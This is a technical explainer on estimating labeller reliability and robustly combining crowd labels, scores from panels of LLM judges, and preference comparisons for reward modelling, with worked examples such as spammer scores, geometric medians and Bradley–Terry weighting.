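Error tables also require a lot of data. With five classes, each labeller's table has 20 free numbers, too many to estimate reliably from a few dozen labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares error tables with GLAD, a simpler model that gives each labeller a single ability and each item a difficulty. GLAD suits pools in which some items are much harder than others. But it assumes errors are symmetric, so it can't represent a labeller who is always right on "no" items and always wrong on "yes" items.

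### The spammer score and MACE

An error table still has to become a single number before an analyst can rank labellers. Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, use the fact that a spammer's answers don't depend on the true label. Let α be the probability that a labeller says "yes" to a "yes" item, and β the probability that the labeller says "no" to a "no" item. For a spammer, α = 1 − β, so the score is

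S = (α + β − 1)².

The score is 0 for a spammer and 1 for a perfect labeller. Someone who always says "no" has sensitivity α = 0 and specificity β = 1, and so scores 0, even if 80% of their answers are correct. Unlike accuracy, the score does not depend on how common each label is.

An honest labeller with 80% accuracy and an inverted labeller whose α and β are both 0.2 each score 0.36. Raykar and Yu intend this, since inverted answers are still useful. They simulated ten good labellers, ten spammers and ten who flipped their labels, and the score ranked all ten spammers below the other twenty. An analyst can find the inverted labellers by leaving out the squaring, since α + β − 1 is negative for them. The unsquared value also works better with the median and the MAD, because squaring gives honest and inverted labellers the same score.

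With K classes, a spammer's error table has identical rows, such as 50%, 25% and 25% whatever the true label. The general score is the sum of the squared differences between every pair of rows, divided by K(K − 1), so a perfect labeller again scores 1.

The score's accuracy depends on the estimates of α and β, which come from gold items or from a method such as Dawid and Skene's. If a random clicker has labelled 20 items and only four were truly "yes", the estimate of α + β − 1 is typically off by about 0.28, nearly half the distance between a spammer and an honest labeller. Raykar and Yu account for this by recomputing the scores on 100 random resamples of the data and ranking labellers by the lower end of the resulting 95% interval, so a labeller with few items needs a very good record to rank highly.

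MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), proposed by Hovy and colleagues in 2013, estimates fewer numbers per labeller. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes it as a way to separate labellers who choose the true label from those who follow another strategy, such as giving every item the same label. A labeller gives the true label with probability θ, called the labeller's *competence*, and otherwise draws an answer from a personal distribution that doesn't depend on the item. An honest labeller with 80% accuracy has a competence of 0.6, because half of the remaining 40% of answers are right by luck. Someone who always says "no" has a competence of 0 and a personal distribution with all its weight on "no".

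For two classes, MACE's θ equals α + β − 1, which is the quantity squared in the spammer score. But θ is a probability and can't be negative, so MACE treats an inverted labeller as a random one and loses the information in their answers. It also can't represent a labeller who confuses two particular classes, because in MACE wrong answers follow the same distribution whatever the true label is.

The table compares these scores when 80% of items are truly "no". Agreement and kappa are with an honest labeller.

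| Labeller | Agreement | Kappa | Spammer score | MACE competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 80% accurate | 68% | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| Random clicker | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inverted | 32% | −0.20 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Always "no" | 68% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These values hold given unlimited data and accurate estimates of the true labels. Coordinated labellers can distort those estimates, and MACE does not protect against them. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) notes that Dawid and Skene's method, MACE and GLAD all assume independent errors.

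### Reputation penalties

Jagabathula and colleagues look for labellers whose answers are outliers. They assume only that honest labellers are in the majority, and they do not model the bad ones. Their method covers yes/no labels and ignores items on which everyone agrees.

The *soft penalty* divides a penalty of 1 equally among the labellers who said "yes" to an item, and another penalty of 1 equally among those who said "no". If four people say "yes" and one says "no", each of the four receives 0.25 and the fifth receives 1. A labeller's final penalty is the average over all disputed items. If there are no adversaries and the average accuracy is above one half, more accurate labellers have lower expected penalties.

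The method also has a guarantee against labellers who always give the same answer, but the conditions are demanding. Let q be the honest share of the pool and μ the honest labellers' average accuracy. Honest labellers have lower expected penalties than constant ones only if qμ is above one half and the label the constant labellers give is not too common. If μ is 80%, the constant share of the pool must be below 37.5% to meet the first condition. The table gives the second condition for five labels per item, calculated from Jagabathula and colleagues' formula.

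| Share of constant labellers | Their label must be correct on fewer than |
|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 80% of items |
| 10% | 72% of items |
| 20% | 60% of items |
| 30% | 37% of items |

If the true label is "no" for 80% of items and a tenth of the labellers always answer "no", these constant labellers receive lower penalties than the honest ones. The soft penalty can therefore miss them, just as the agreement rate can. When the conditions hold, the share of constant labellers that the method misses goes to zero as the pool grows, provided the number of labels per person also grows slowly.

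Coordinated labellers can defeat the soft penalty even when they are a small minority of the pool. Suppose 50 honest labellers, who never make mistakes, label ten items each, so each of 100 items gets five correct labels. Ten adversaries then give the wrong label to all 100 items. On every item, the five honest labellers receive a penalty of 0.2 each and the ten adversaries 0.1 each. Majority vote and Dawid and Skene's method get every item wrong.

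The *hard penalty* is designed for this case. For each disputed item, one person who said "yes" and one who said "no" each receive a full penalty of 1. An algorithm chooses these people to spread the penalties as evenly as possible, then adds up each person's penalties without averaging. In the example, the 50 honest labellers share 100 penalties, or two each, while the ten adversaries share another 100, or ten each. However, an honest person who labels many disputed items can also build up a large total.

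No method can stop such attacks completely. If each item has r honest labels, k coordinated labellers can imitate honest labellers with the answers reversed, making the true labels of at least about k/(2r) items impossible to determine. Jagabathula and colleagues show that a labelling rule based on the hard penalty keeps the damage within a constant factor of the minimum under certain conditions, including that honest labellers are perfectly accurate.

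They also tested the penalties on five public datasets by removing up to ten workers and then estimating the labels with existing methods. With the hard penalty, the accuracy of majority vote rose by 0.5 to 6.2 percentage points. The largest gain was on one of the sets of relevance judgements, where removing two workers raised accuracy from 74.3% to 80.5%. On the same data, a version of Dawid and Skene's method improved from 70.2% to 81.2%. The soft penalty usually helped less.

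These gains are optimistic because Jagabathula and colleagues report the best result from removing one to ten workers, and an analyst without the true labels wouldn't know how many to remove. Across all the numbers they tried, removing workers with the hard penalty left accuracy unchanged or improved it in 70% of cases and lowered it in the other 30%.

A simulation shows more clearly which workers the penalties remove. About 30 of the 100 workers were adversaries, and half of the items were truly "yes". When the adversaries clicked at random, 89% to 94% of the ten workers removed were either adversaries or honest workers with less than 85% accuracy. When the adversaries always said "yes", the figure was only 70% to 77%, despite the balanced classes.

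### Rank-one completion

Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, return to agreement rates but use the whole pattern of agreement between pairs. For yes/no labels, define a labeller's *skill* as s = 2p − 1, where p is the labeller's accuracy. Skill is 1 for a perfect labeller, 0 for a random clicker and −1 for someone who is always wrong. If errors are independent and each labeller is equally accurate on both classes, then

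2 × agreement rate − 1 = s₁ × s₂.

Two honest labellers with 80% accuracy each have a skill of 0.6. They agree with probability 0.68, and 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36, the product of their skills. A table of these values for all pairs is a multiplication table of skills, or a *rank-one matrix*. The analyst can use it to calculate skills without knowing any true labels. For example, with three labellers, multiplying the value for labellers 1 and 2 by the value for labellers 1 and 3, then dividing by the value for labellers 2 and 3, gives s₁², the square of labeller 1's skill.

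Bad labellers produce rows and columns that don't fit the multiplication table. Ma and Olshevsky limit these labellers' influence by trimming extreme values, as in the trimmed mean. Their algorithm calculates one estimate of a labeller's skill from each colleague by dividing the pair's value by the colleague's current estimated skill. It drops the F highest and F lowest of these estimates, averages the rest, and repeats this for everyone until the skill estimates settle.

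Suppose that an honest labeller's agreement rates with five colleagues are 68%, 66.5%, 69.5%, 68% and 95%, where the last colleague copies most of the honest labeller's answers. If every colleague has an estimated skill of 0.6, these rates give five estimates of the honest labeller's skill: 0.6, 0.55, 0.65, 0.6 and 1.5, which average 0.78. With F = 1, the algorithm drops 1.5 and 0.55 and returns 0.62, close to the true value of 0.6. A final weighted vote then gives more weight to labellers with higher skills.

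If the agreement rates are known exactly, the method recovers every honest labeller's skill, provided that each labeller shares items with at most F bad labellers and the network of shared items is dense enough. Ma and Olshevsky prove exactly how dense it must be. When the pairs of labellers who share items are random, the proportion of bad labellers the method can tolerate falls towards zero as the pool grows, but very slowly. By their formula, it is still about 16% for ten billion people.

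The method has a weakness because it assumes that each labeller is equally accurate on both classes. When 80% of items are truly "no", a labeller who always says "no" agrees with honest ones 68% of the time, which gives a value of 0.36. That fits the multiplication table perfectly, so the method assigns this labeller a skill of 0.6, the same as an honest one. The only values that don't fit are those between two labellers who both always say "no", since they always agree, and the algorithm may trim these values as outliers.

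Ma and Olshevsky tested the method on 17 public datasets to which they had added corrupted workers. It was the most accurate on 16, and on five large datasets it was the only method that could handle corruption of around half the workers. Other methods did better on some of the datasets without the added workers.

Tests by Traganitis and Giannakis on six real datasets with added adversaries partly confirm this. The rank-one method was more accurate than both majority vote and Dawid and Skene's method until about half of the labellers were adversaries, but it lost accuracy when the adversaries behaved like ordinary fallible labellers on the items they weren't attacking. Traganitis and Giannakis had already removed everyone who gave every item the same label, so their results don't show how well the method handles such labellers. Their own method, which looks for a group of labellers whose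 agreement rates fit Dawid and Skene's model, was more accurate in most settings. It doesn't require labellers to be equally accurate on every class, but with K classes it requires more than K² honest labellers.

### Comparisons with majority vote

Recent comparisons show no consistent winner among these methods and majority vote, which treats everyone as equally reliable. In *crowd-hpo*, Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025) tested 13 ways of training classifiers on crowd labels, using 35 real datasets, and found that the ranking depends on how carefully the analyst tunes each method's settings. On one dataset of news articles, the method that came first with default settings fell to fifth after tuning, while another rose from ninth to first. Researchers who tune only their own method can therefore easily make it look best.

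With a moderate number of fairly good labellers, majority vote is hard to beat. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) uses it to combine labels from eleven language models, and cites earlier studies in which it outperformed Dawid and Skene's method and GLAD with 10 to 20 labellers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends the more complex methods when kappa between language models is below 0.4, or when one language model seems to have a systematic bias. That threshold is a rough guide at best, since honest labellers with 80% accuracy have a kappa of only 0.36 even when the classes are balanced.

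Some software offers a compromise called WAWA, which *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) describes as a weighted vote that repeatedly adjusts each labeller's weight according to agreement with the current consensus. It needs only one number per labeller, but someone who always gives the most common label can get as much weight as an honest labeller. The confidence attached to weighted votes may also be misleading, and *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) finds that temperature scaling, a standard correction for probabilities that are too high or too low, doesn't fix this problem.

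Language models are difficult for all these methods because the models tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compares ways of combining nine language models' labels on four datasets with known answers. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, Dawid and Skene's method was right on 70.7% of items and majority vote on 72.0%. On AlphaNLI, where the task is to choose the more plausible explanation of an event, Dawid and Skene's method scored 89.5% and majority vote 88.7%. The two methods were within 0.1 points of each other on the other two datasets. When several models share an error, Dawid and Skene's method can overestimate their accuracy because they agree, and underestimate the accuracy of the models that were right.

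## Panels of LLM judges and scores with several parts

LLM judges usually score several attributes of an answer at once. HelpSteer2's marking scheme has five, so each judge returns five numbers. Statisticians treat these as one point with five coordinates, called a *score vector*. An analyst can combine the judges' scores and check for unreliable ones separately for each attribute, but this ignores how the attributes are usually correlated.

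### Ordinary on each attribute, odd in combination

Suppose a panel scores helpfulness and correctness. After subtracting the item medians, honest judges' residuals have a standard deviation of 1 point on each attribute and a correlation of 0.9, so a judge that scores high on one usually scores high on the other. Now suppose one judge scores 1.5 points too high on helpfulness and 1.5 points too low on correctness. Each error is 1.5 standard deviations, which is within every common cutoff. But the difference between an honest judge's two residuals has a standard deviation of only √(2 × (1 − 0.9)) = 0.45 points, and this judge's difference is 3 points, or 6.7 standard deviations.

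Acharya and colleagues give another example, in which an answer deserves 2.5 on each of two attributes, scored from 0 to 5, and a bad judge returns (0, 5). They argue that each score looks plausible by itself, so a method that handles one attribute at a time would not detect the bad judge. This example is less convincing, because a score of 0 is far from the other judges' scores on the first attribute alone.

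### Three medians for score vectors

The *coordinate-wise median* is the ordinary median of each attribute. It takes very little compute, but it can return a combination that no judge would accept. If three judges each find a serious fault in a different attribute and give (0, 4, 4), (4, 0, 4) and (4, 4, 0), the coordinate-wise median is a perfect (4, 4, 4).

The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to the score vectors. For these three judges, it is 2.67 on each attribute. With a single attribute, it is the ordinary median. Because the geometric median uses straight-line distance, an attribute scored from 0 to 100 will dominate one scored from 0 to 4 unless the analyst rescales them first.

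The *Tukey median* is the point with the greatest depth, a measure of how deeply the data surround a point. With two attributes, a point's depth is the smallest share of score vectors that a line through the point can leave on one side. With more attributes, a flat surface replaces the line.

| Median | Breakdown point in a large pool | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise | 1/2 | One sort per attribute |
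| Geometric | 1/2 | Repeated weighted averages |
| Tukey, two or more attributes | 1/3 if honest scores are symmetric, otherwise as low as 1/(number of attributes + 1) | Rises steeply with the number of attributes |

Acharya and colleagues wrongly state that the Tukey median has a breakdown point of 1/2 for any number of attributes. The values in the table come from Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), *When does the Tukey Median work?* They also prove that the breakdown point for symmetric scores falls to 1/4 with three or more attributes if bad scores can replace honest ones rather than only be added to them. Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, likewise put the Tukey median's breakdown point at 1/3.

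The Tukey median also cannot rule out a bad judge's scores in small panels. With three judges and at least two attributes, every point in the triangle formed by their score vectors normally has the same depth of 1/3, so the median is the whole triangle, including the corner at the bad judge's scores. With five attributes, the same problem affects panels of up to six judges.

The coordinate-wise and geometric medians often agree. In the example with the bad vector (0, 5), suppose three honest judges give (2.4, 2.5), (2.5, 2.6) and (2.6, 2.4). Both medians of the four vectors are (2.45, 2.55), so using joint distance doesn't help here. The geometric median also doesn't account for correlation between attributes. A judge who is 1.5 points too high on both attributes is as far from the centre as one who is 1.5 too high on one and 1.5 too low on the other, although only the second pattern is unusual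 when the attributes are positively correlated.

### The Weiszfeld iteration

No formula gives the geometric median directly when there are several attributes, so software approximates it in steps, usually with a method Endre Weiszfeld published in 1937. Suppose two honest judges give (4, 3) and (3, 4), and a parsing failure records a third judge's scores as (0, 0).

1. Start at the ordinary mean, (2.33, 2.33).
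2. Measure the distance from this point to each score vector. The distances are 1.80, 1.80 and 3.30.
3. Give each judge a weight of 1 divided by the distance, which is 0.56, 0.56 and 0.30.
4. Move to the weighted mean of the score vectors, (2.75, 2.75).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the point barely moves.

Both coordinates rise from 2.33 through 2.75, 3.01, 3.13, 3.19 and 3.20, and settle at 3.21. By then the failed judge's share of the total weight has dropped from a third to 8%. The result is 0.41 points from the midpoint of the two honest vectors, compared with 0.71 for the coordinate-wise median, (3, 3), and 1.65 for the mean.

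If the current point equals a judge's vector, step 3 divides by zero. Acharya and colleagues prevent this by setting a small minimum distance. The whole calculation takes microseconds, while a single language model judgement takes seconds.

### What the error bound guarantees

Acharya and colleagues propose the geometric median as a replacement for the mean in panels of LLM judges, and call the method RoPoLL. Their preprint gives a bound on its error that rests on a simple geometric fact. If all but a share α of the score vectors lie within a distance r of the true one, the geometric median lies within

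r × (1 − α)/√(1 − 2α)

of it, wherever the remaining vectors are. The multiplier is 1.01 when α is 10%, 1.11 at 30%, 1.34 at 40% and 3.6 at 49%. It therefore hardly matters until the bad share is close to one half, where it grows in proportion to 1/√(1 − 2α). One passage in the preprint gives this growth as 1/(1 − 2α), but the theorem has the square root.

The theorem then takes r from the honest judges' typical error, which grows with the number of attributes, and adds a safety margin β to α. Adding judges reduces the chance that the bound fails, but not the bound itself. With N independent judges, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − exp(−Nβ²/2), where β must be less than 1/2 − α.

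This guarantee is weak for a small panel. If α is 10%, the probability with which the theorem guarantees the bound is at most 21% for three judges, and reaching 95% takes at least 38 judges. Acharya and colleagues also prove a version for correlated judges, but acknowledge that the probability it gives is uninformative for the three-judge panels they use. The practical case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

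### Thirteen judges and four kinds of corruption

Acharya and colleagues collected scores from 13 open-weight models with between 4 billion and 675 billion parameters. The models scored 1,000 HelpSteer2 answers on five attributes and 1,000 UltraFeedback answers on four. UltraFeedback's reference scores come from GPT-4. For HelpSteer3, the models scored both answers in each pair, and the difference became a single preference score. The preprint describes the full validation set of 2,017 pairs, but its data table lists 100 pairs as used in the evaluation. The geometric median has no advantage over the coordinate-wise median on HelpSteer3, because the two are the same when each judge's rating is a single number.

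They formed four panels of three judges from these models. They then replaced between 10% and 50% of the individual judgements with bad ones, and compared the pooled scores with the reference scores. The table compares the geometric median's root-mean-square error with the mean's.

| Injected judgement | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Mean better, by up to 6.4% |
| Zero on every attribute | Within 0.3 points of each other |
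| Mirror image of the true scores | Within 0.3 points of each other |
| Lowest or highest score at random on each attribute | Geometric median better; 1.18 against about 1.45 for one panel on HelpSteer2 at 30% |
| Unlimited values, centred 10 points above the truth | Geometric median far better; 9.2 against 4,951 for one panel on HelpSteer2 at 40% |
| True scores plus moderate random noise | Mean slightly better |

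The last row is a control, in which Acharya and colleagues used the true scores plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 as the "bad" judgements. All the pooled scores became more accurate as the share of "bad" judgements rose, because these noisy scores were closer to the truth than the models' real judgements.

The error of 9.2 for unlimited values is still poor. HelpSteer2's scale runs from 0 to 4, so always answering 2 would give a far smaller error. At 40% corruption, at least two of the three judgements are bad on 35% of items, and no median can protect the result on those items. Rejecting values outside the scale would have helped more than any choice of average.

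The random extremes are a fairer test, and the geometric median also beat the coordinate-wise median on them. This is partly because its error is smaller when most of the panel is bad. Suppose the honest judge gives 2 on all five attributes, and two bad judges return mixtures of 0s and 4s that agree on three attributes. On those three, the coordinate-wise median equals the bad judges' shared score, which puts it 3.5 points from the honest vector. The mean is 2.3 points away and the geometric median is 1.8 points away.

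Acharya and colleagues emphasise that their panel, whose models have 38 billion parameters in total, had an error of 1.18, compared with 1.55 for a single judge with 675 billion. But they had also corrupted 30% of the single judge's scores, and there were no other judges' scores to offset the bad ones. The plain mean of the small panel's scores also had a lower error than the single judge.

### Why the mean keeps up when bad scores are zeros

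Acharya and colleagues say the gap is small for zeros and mirror images because such scores can leave the mean roughly unchanged. That explanation works for bad scores near the middle of the scale, but zero is the lowest score on HelpSteer2.

The size of the panel offers a better explanation. Suppose that honest judges agree perfectly, and that each of three judgements is independently replaced by zeros with probability r. One zero does no harm to the median, but two zeros move it all the way to zero, while the mean moves only two thirds of the way. Root-mean-square error penalises these complete failures heavily. If D is the distance from the true score to zero, the mean squared errors are

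D² × (r + 2r²)/3 for the mean, and D² × (3r² − 2r³) for the median.

The median is more accurate than the mean when r is below 1/6, and less accurate when r is above it. With five judges, this threshold is about 24%. Honest disagreement between judges changes the exact figures, but most of the injected rates were above 1/6.

Natural failures were much rarer. Parsing failures averaged 0.6% on HelpSteer2, 3.4% on HelpSteer3 and zero on UltraFeedback. At a rate of 3.4%, the median has about half the mean's error, according to the formulas. The smallest judge, Gemma-4B, did worst, failing on 33% of HelpSteer3's multilingual prompts. These rates cover only parsing failures, and nobody knows how often judges return well-formed scores that are badly wrong.

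Parsing failures are also the easiest to handle, because the software can detect them. It can then leave the cell empty or prompt the model again. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) used repeat prompts with five language models that scored medical answers for harm. When the parser found no score, the software prompted the same model for a whole number from 0 to 10, and if that failed too, for "low", "medium" or "high". About 2% of the 99,715 scores came from these retries, and no model failed all three attempts.

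### When judges fail together

A median protects a panel only if its judges fail on different items. RoPoLL's judges share marking instructions and a parser, so one ambiguous instruction or parser bug can affect all of them.

Acharya and colleagues measured how often pairs of judges succeed or fail together. They counted a judgement as a success if it parsed and fell within a chosen distance of the reference score, and as a failure otherwise. Across two benchmarks and three choices of distance, the average correlation between judges was 0.45 to 0.53. Parsing failures were rare on both benchmarks, so most failures were inaccurate scores. The correlation between parsing failures alone could be quite different.

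To see what such a correlation does, suppose that each judge fails on 10% of items. If failures are independent, the chance that at least three of five judges fail on the same item is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.86%.

The *beta-binomial* model represents correlated failures by giving each item its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution. Most items are then easy for every judge, but nearly all judges fail on a few. The table shows how often a majority of the panel fails.

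| Panel | Independent | Correlation 0.45 | Correlation 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges | 2.8% | 8.5% | 9.0% |
| Five judges | 0.9% | 8.0% | 8.6% |
| Unlimited judges | 0% | 7% | 8% |

Going from three judges to five removes more than two thirds of the majority failures if judges fail independently, but about one in twenty if their failures are correlated. In the correlated case, no number of extra judges can remove most of the majority failures. A model other than the beta-binomial with the same correlation would give somewhat different figures, but any model in which a few items cause most judges to fail leads to a similar conclusion.

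RoPoLL's experiments corrupted each judgement separately, so they did not test this danger. They do show that adding judges helps little, even without injected corruption. The correlation between judges' scores averaged 0.49 on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. If the judges' errors are as correlated as their scores, even an unlimited panel is only as precise as 2.0 independent judges on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and 1.4 on UltraFeedback. In the experiments, accuracy improved sharply from one judge to three but barely with a fourth.

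An organiser can therefore gain more from adding a judge that fails in different ways than from adding another similar one. Models from different developers may help, as may separately written marking instructions. An item is also worth sending to a person when several judges' outputs for it fail to parse, because it was probably difficult for the remaining judges too.

### Two bad judges out of five

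Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa had a panel of five models score every answer from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, and took the median score for each kind. They say that if at most two models are unreliable, this result equals the median of the three reliable ones. That claim is too strong, because the median of five only guarantees that two bad scores can't move the result outside the range of the other three.

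Two bad scores out of five don't change the median if they lie on opposite sides of the reliable ones. If the reliable scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and the bad ones are 0 and 1, the median of all five is 0.2, the same as the median of the reliable three. But if both bad scores are 1, the median rises to 0.4, the highest reliable score. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa classify an answer as "critical" when any of the seven medians reaches 0.4, so this change alone would make the answer critical.

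One of their worked examples contradicts the claim. The question described a girl with the textbook signs of typhoid fever, and the answer under review correctly named the bacterium that causes it. The five models scored the answer's informational harm at 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, giving a median of 0.6 and a "critical" verdict. Two models, with scores of 0.6 and 0.7, had wrongly claimed that this bacterium was not the most likely cause. Without those two, the median would have been 0.5 and the verdict the same. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa acknowledge that the verdict may be a false alarm.

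Bad scores on the same side also shift the median by a predictable amount. Suppose honest scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. With three judges and one bad score far above the rest, the median is the higher of the two honest scores, which is 5.6 points too high on average. With five judges and two such bad scores, the median is the highest of the three honest scores, which is 8.5 points too high on average.

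### From a pooled score to a bad judge

For score vectors, the procedure for finding a bad judge resembles the one for single ratings:

1. Rescale the attributes so that honest judges vary about equally on each.
2. For each item, compute the geometric median of the other judges' score vectors.
3. Measure the distance from this point to the judge's own vector.
4. Record the judge's median distance over all items and, to catch occasional failures, the share of items on which the distance exceeds a fixed limit.

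With three judges, step 2 leaves only two vectors, and every point on the line segment between them has the same total distance to the two. Comparing the three pairs of judges is simpler. If judges A and B are typically 0.5 points apart and both are about 2 points from C, then C is the outlier, although A and B may share a fault.

Straight-line distance would still miss the judge in the first example, whose scores for helpfulness and correctness moved in opposite directions. The *Mahalanobis distance* takes the correlation into account. For two residuals u and v, each divided by its standard deviation, and a correlation of ρ, it is

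√((u² − 2ρuv + v²)/(1 − ρ²)).

With ρ = 0.9, residuals of 1.5 and −1.5 give a distance of 6.7, while 1.5 and 1.5 give only 1.5. If honest residuals are normally distributed, 97.5% of honest pairs have a distance below 2.7. The analyst needs robust estimates of the standard deviations and the correlation, because the residuals used to estimate them include those of the bad judges. One robust estimator extends Tukey's depth from the centre of the data to its spread and correlation. Adrover and Ruiz show that this estimator has a breakdown point of 1/3 when the centre is known, so it suits a pool in which bad judgements are clearly in the minority.

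Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa's data give an example of such a comparison for single scores. For each of 19,943 combinations of an answer and a kind of harm, they checked whether one model's score was more than 0.05 further from the panel's median than any other model's score.

| Model | Share of cases as the lone outlier | Average correlation with the other models |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-32B | 2.6% | 0.45 |
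| Ministral-14B | 5.8% | 0.45 |
| Nemotron-30B | 12.5% | 0.39 |
| Gemma3-27B | 13.5% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 13.9% | 0.34 |

Robust z-scores are misleading in a panel this small. The median share is 12.5% and the scaled MAD is 2.1 percentage points, so OLMo has a z-score of −4.8 and Ministral one of −3.2. A two-sided rule with a cutoff of 3 would flag these two models, even though they stray least, and a one-sided rule would flag none. Five judges are too few to show how much reliable judges normally differ, so the limit has to be based on other data, such as gold items or the judges' past results on similar work.

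The two models that differ most from the panel need different treatment. Gemma gave the highest average scores but correlated most strongly with the other models, so much of its distance may come from severity, which an analyst can subtract. Qwen had the lowest correlation. It scored informational harm at only 0.4 times the panel's average, and psychological and economic harm at about 1.5 times. No single correction can remove this pattern, though an analyst could drop Qwen's scores for informational harm and keep the rest.

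A small distance from the panel's median also doesn't prove that a judge is reliable. Ministral's score matched the median in 71% of cases, more often than any other model's, but it had written all the answers under review and judged them the most leniently. In the typhoid example, Ministral was the only outlier, scoring 0.3 against a median of 0.6, but it was probably closer to the truth than the rest of the panel. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa had no doctors' ratings to settle such cases.

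## Preference comparisons and learned rewards

When labellers only choose the better of two answers, there are no scores from which to take a median. RLHF developers instead estimate scores, called *rewards*, from the choices, and bad labellers distort those estimates.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Developers usually link choices to rewards through the *Bradley–Terry model*. If answers A and B to the same prompt have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

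P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal rewards, a rater has a 50% chance of choosing either one. The chance of choosing the response with the higher reward is 73% when the rewards differ by 1 and 95% when they differ by 3. Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change them.

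For a single pair that many people have compared, the estimated difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds. If 80% prefer A, the odds are 4 to 1 and the difference is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared, so it computes rewards from features of the text. In the simplest version, the reward is *linear*, meaning a weighted sum of the features. Liu and colleagues show that fitting the weights is then a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features.

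Inverted choices distort the estimated reward difference most when the preference is clear. Suppose honest labellers prefer A 99% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 4.60. If a tenth of the choices come from people who invert their answers, A wins 89% of the time and the estimate drops to 2.11. If honest labellers prefer A only 60% of the time, the same contamination lowers the estimate from 0.41 to 0.32. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a related result, in which one group of answers wins most of its comparisons with another group but gets a lower average reward because a few of its answers lose heavily.

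### Which comparisons the bad labeller saw

A labeller's influence on a feature's learned weight depends on their share of the comparisons that involve that feature. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, but in only 50 of them does exactly one answer cite sources. The answers are otherwise equally good, and honest labellers choose the one with sources 80% of the time, so the weight on citing sources should be 1.39. If one labeller made 25 of those 50 comparisons, or 0.25% of the dataset, and inverted every choice, the answers with sources would win half the time and the estimated weight would be zero. If the feature had appeared in 5,000 comparisons, the same 25 inverted choices would have lowered its weight only to 1.37.

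A theorem by Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, generalizes this. A model trained on pooled comparisons benefits or harms each person as much, on average, as a lottery would. For each comparison, the lottery picks a labeller with probability equal to their share of the labels on it and follows that labeller's choice. The theorem assumes linear rewards and the same mix of comparisons in training and in use. It also assumes that the model picks answers with Bradley–Terry probabilities, but a chatbot trained hard on its reward gives the highest-scoring answer more often than those probabilities imply.

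### Treating comparisons as flipped

The simplest defence assumes that each recorded choice has the same probability f of being flipped. The probability of recording a preference for A is then

(1 − f) × σ(r_A − r_B) + f × σ(r_B − r_A).

With f = 10%, the formula recovers the correct difference of 4.60 from the 89% win rate above. But it doesn't help with the 50 comparisons about sources, where the observed win rate is 50%, because correcting 50% for random flips still gives 50%. The flips are concentrated in one person's work, and the formula doesn't account for who made each choice.

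Early work on corrupted preference data mostly took this view. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes three studies from 2024. Mandal and colleagues let an adversary alter a fixed share of the samples, including the behaviour being compared, while Bukharin and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues considered only flipped choices. Robust DPO corrects the training objective for random flips. Crowd-BT, an older ranking method, gave each annotator a separate probability of answering correctly, so it could detect someone who reversed every choice, but it ranked a fixed list of items and couldn't score new ones.

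### Weighting each labeller

A second defence multiplies the reward difference by a number αₖ for each labeller k, so that labeller k prefers A with probability σ(αₖ(r_A − r_B)). An αₖ of 1 gives the ordinary model, 0 describes random clicking, and a negative value describes inverted answers. Training estimates αₖ from all of labeller k's comparisons. If the person who inverted the 25 choices about sources also inverted hundreds of others, training can estimate a negative αₖ from the others, which turns the 25 into useful evidence.

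As with Dawid and Skene's method, a reversed solution fits the data equally well, in this case one where every reward and every αₖ has the opposite sign. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by starting with equal values of αₖ and rewards of zero, so that the larger group of labellers determines the signs. In simulations with three reliable labellers and one who favoured the worse option, this gave the correct signs in all 200 runs, while starting from large random rewards did so in only 36%. The method gave a weight near zero to simulated labellers who reversed their preferences only some of the time, because their answers had no stable pattern to invert.

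Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply reliability weights to chatbot training. They build on methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Convert each annotator's judgement of a pair into "first", "second" or "tie".
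2. Estimate each annotator's error table, as Dawid and Skene did, along with the true preference for each pair. An annotator's *reliability* is the average probability of giving the correct label, taken over the three possible true labels.
3. Drop the pairs whose most probable true label is a tie.
4. Weight each remaining pair by how strongly its annotators agree, counting reliable annotators' votes more.

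With the version of the formula that they compare with alternatives, the weights in step 4 range only from 0.50, when the reliability-weighted vote on a pair is evenly split, to 0.88, when it is unanimous. A unanimous pair gets 0.88 no matter how unreliable its annotators are, because the formula compares them only with each other.

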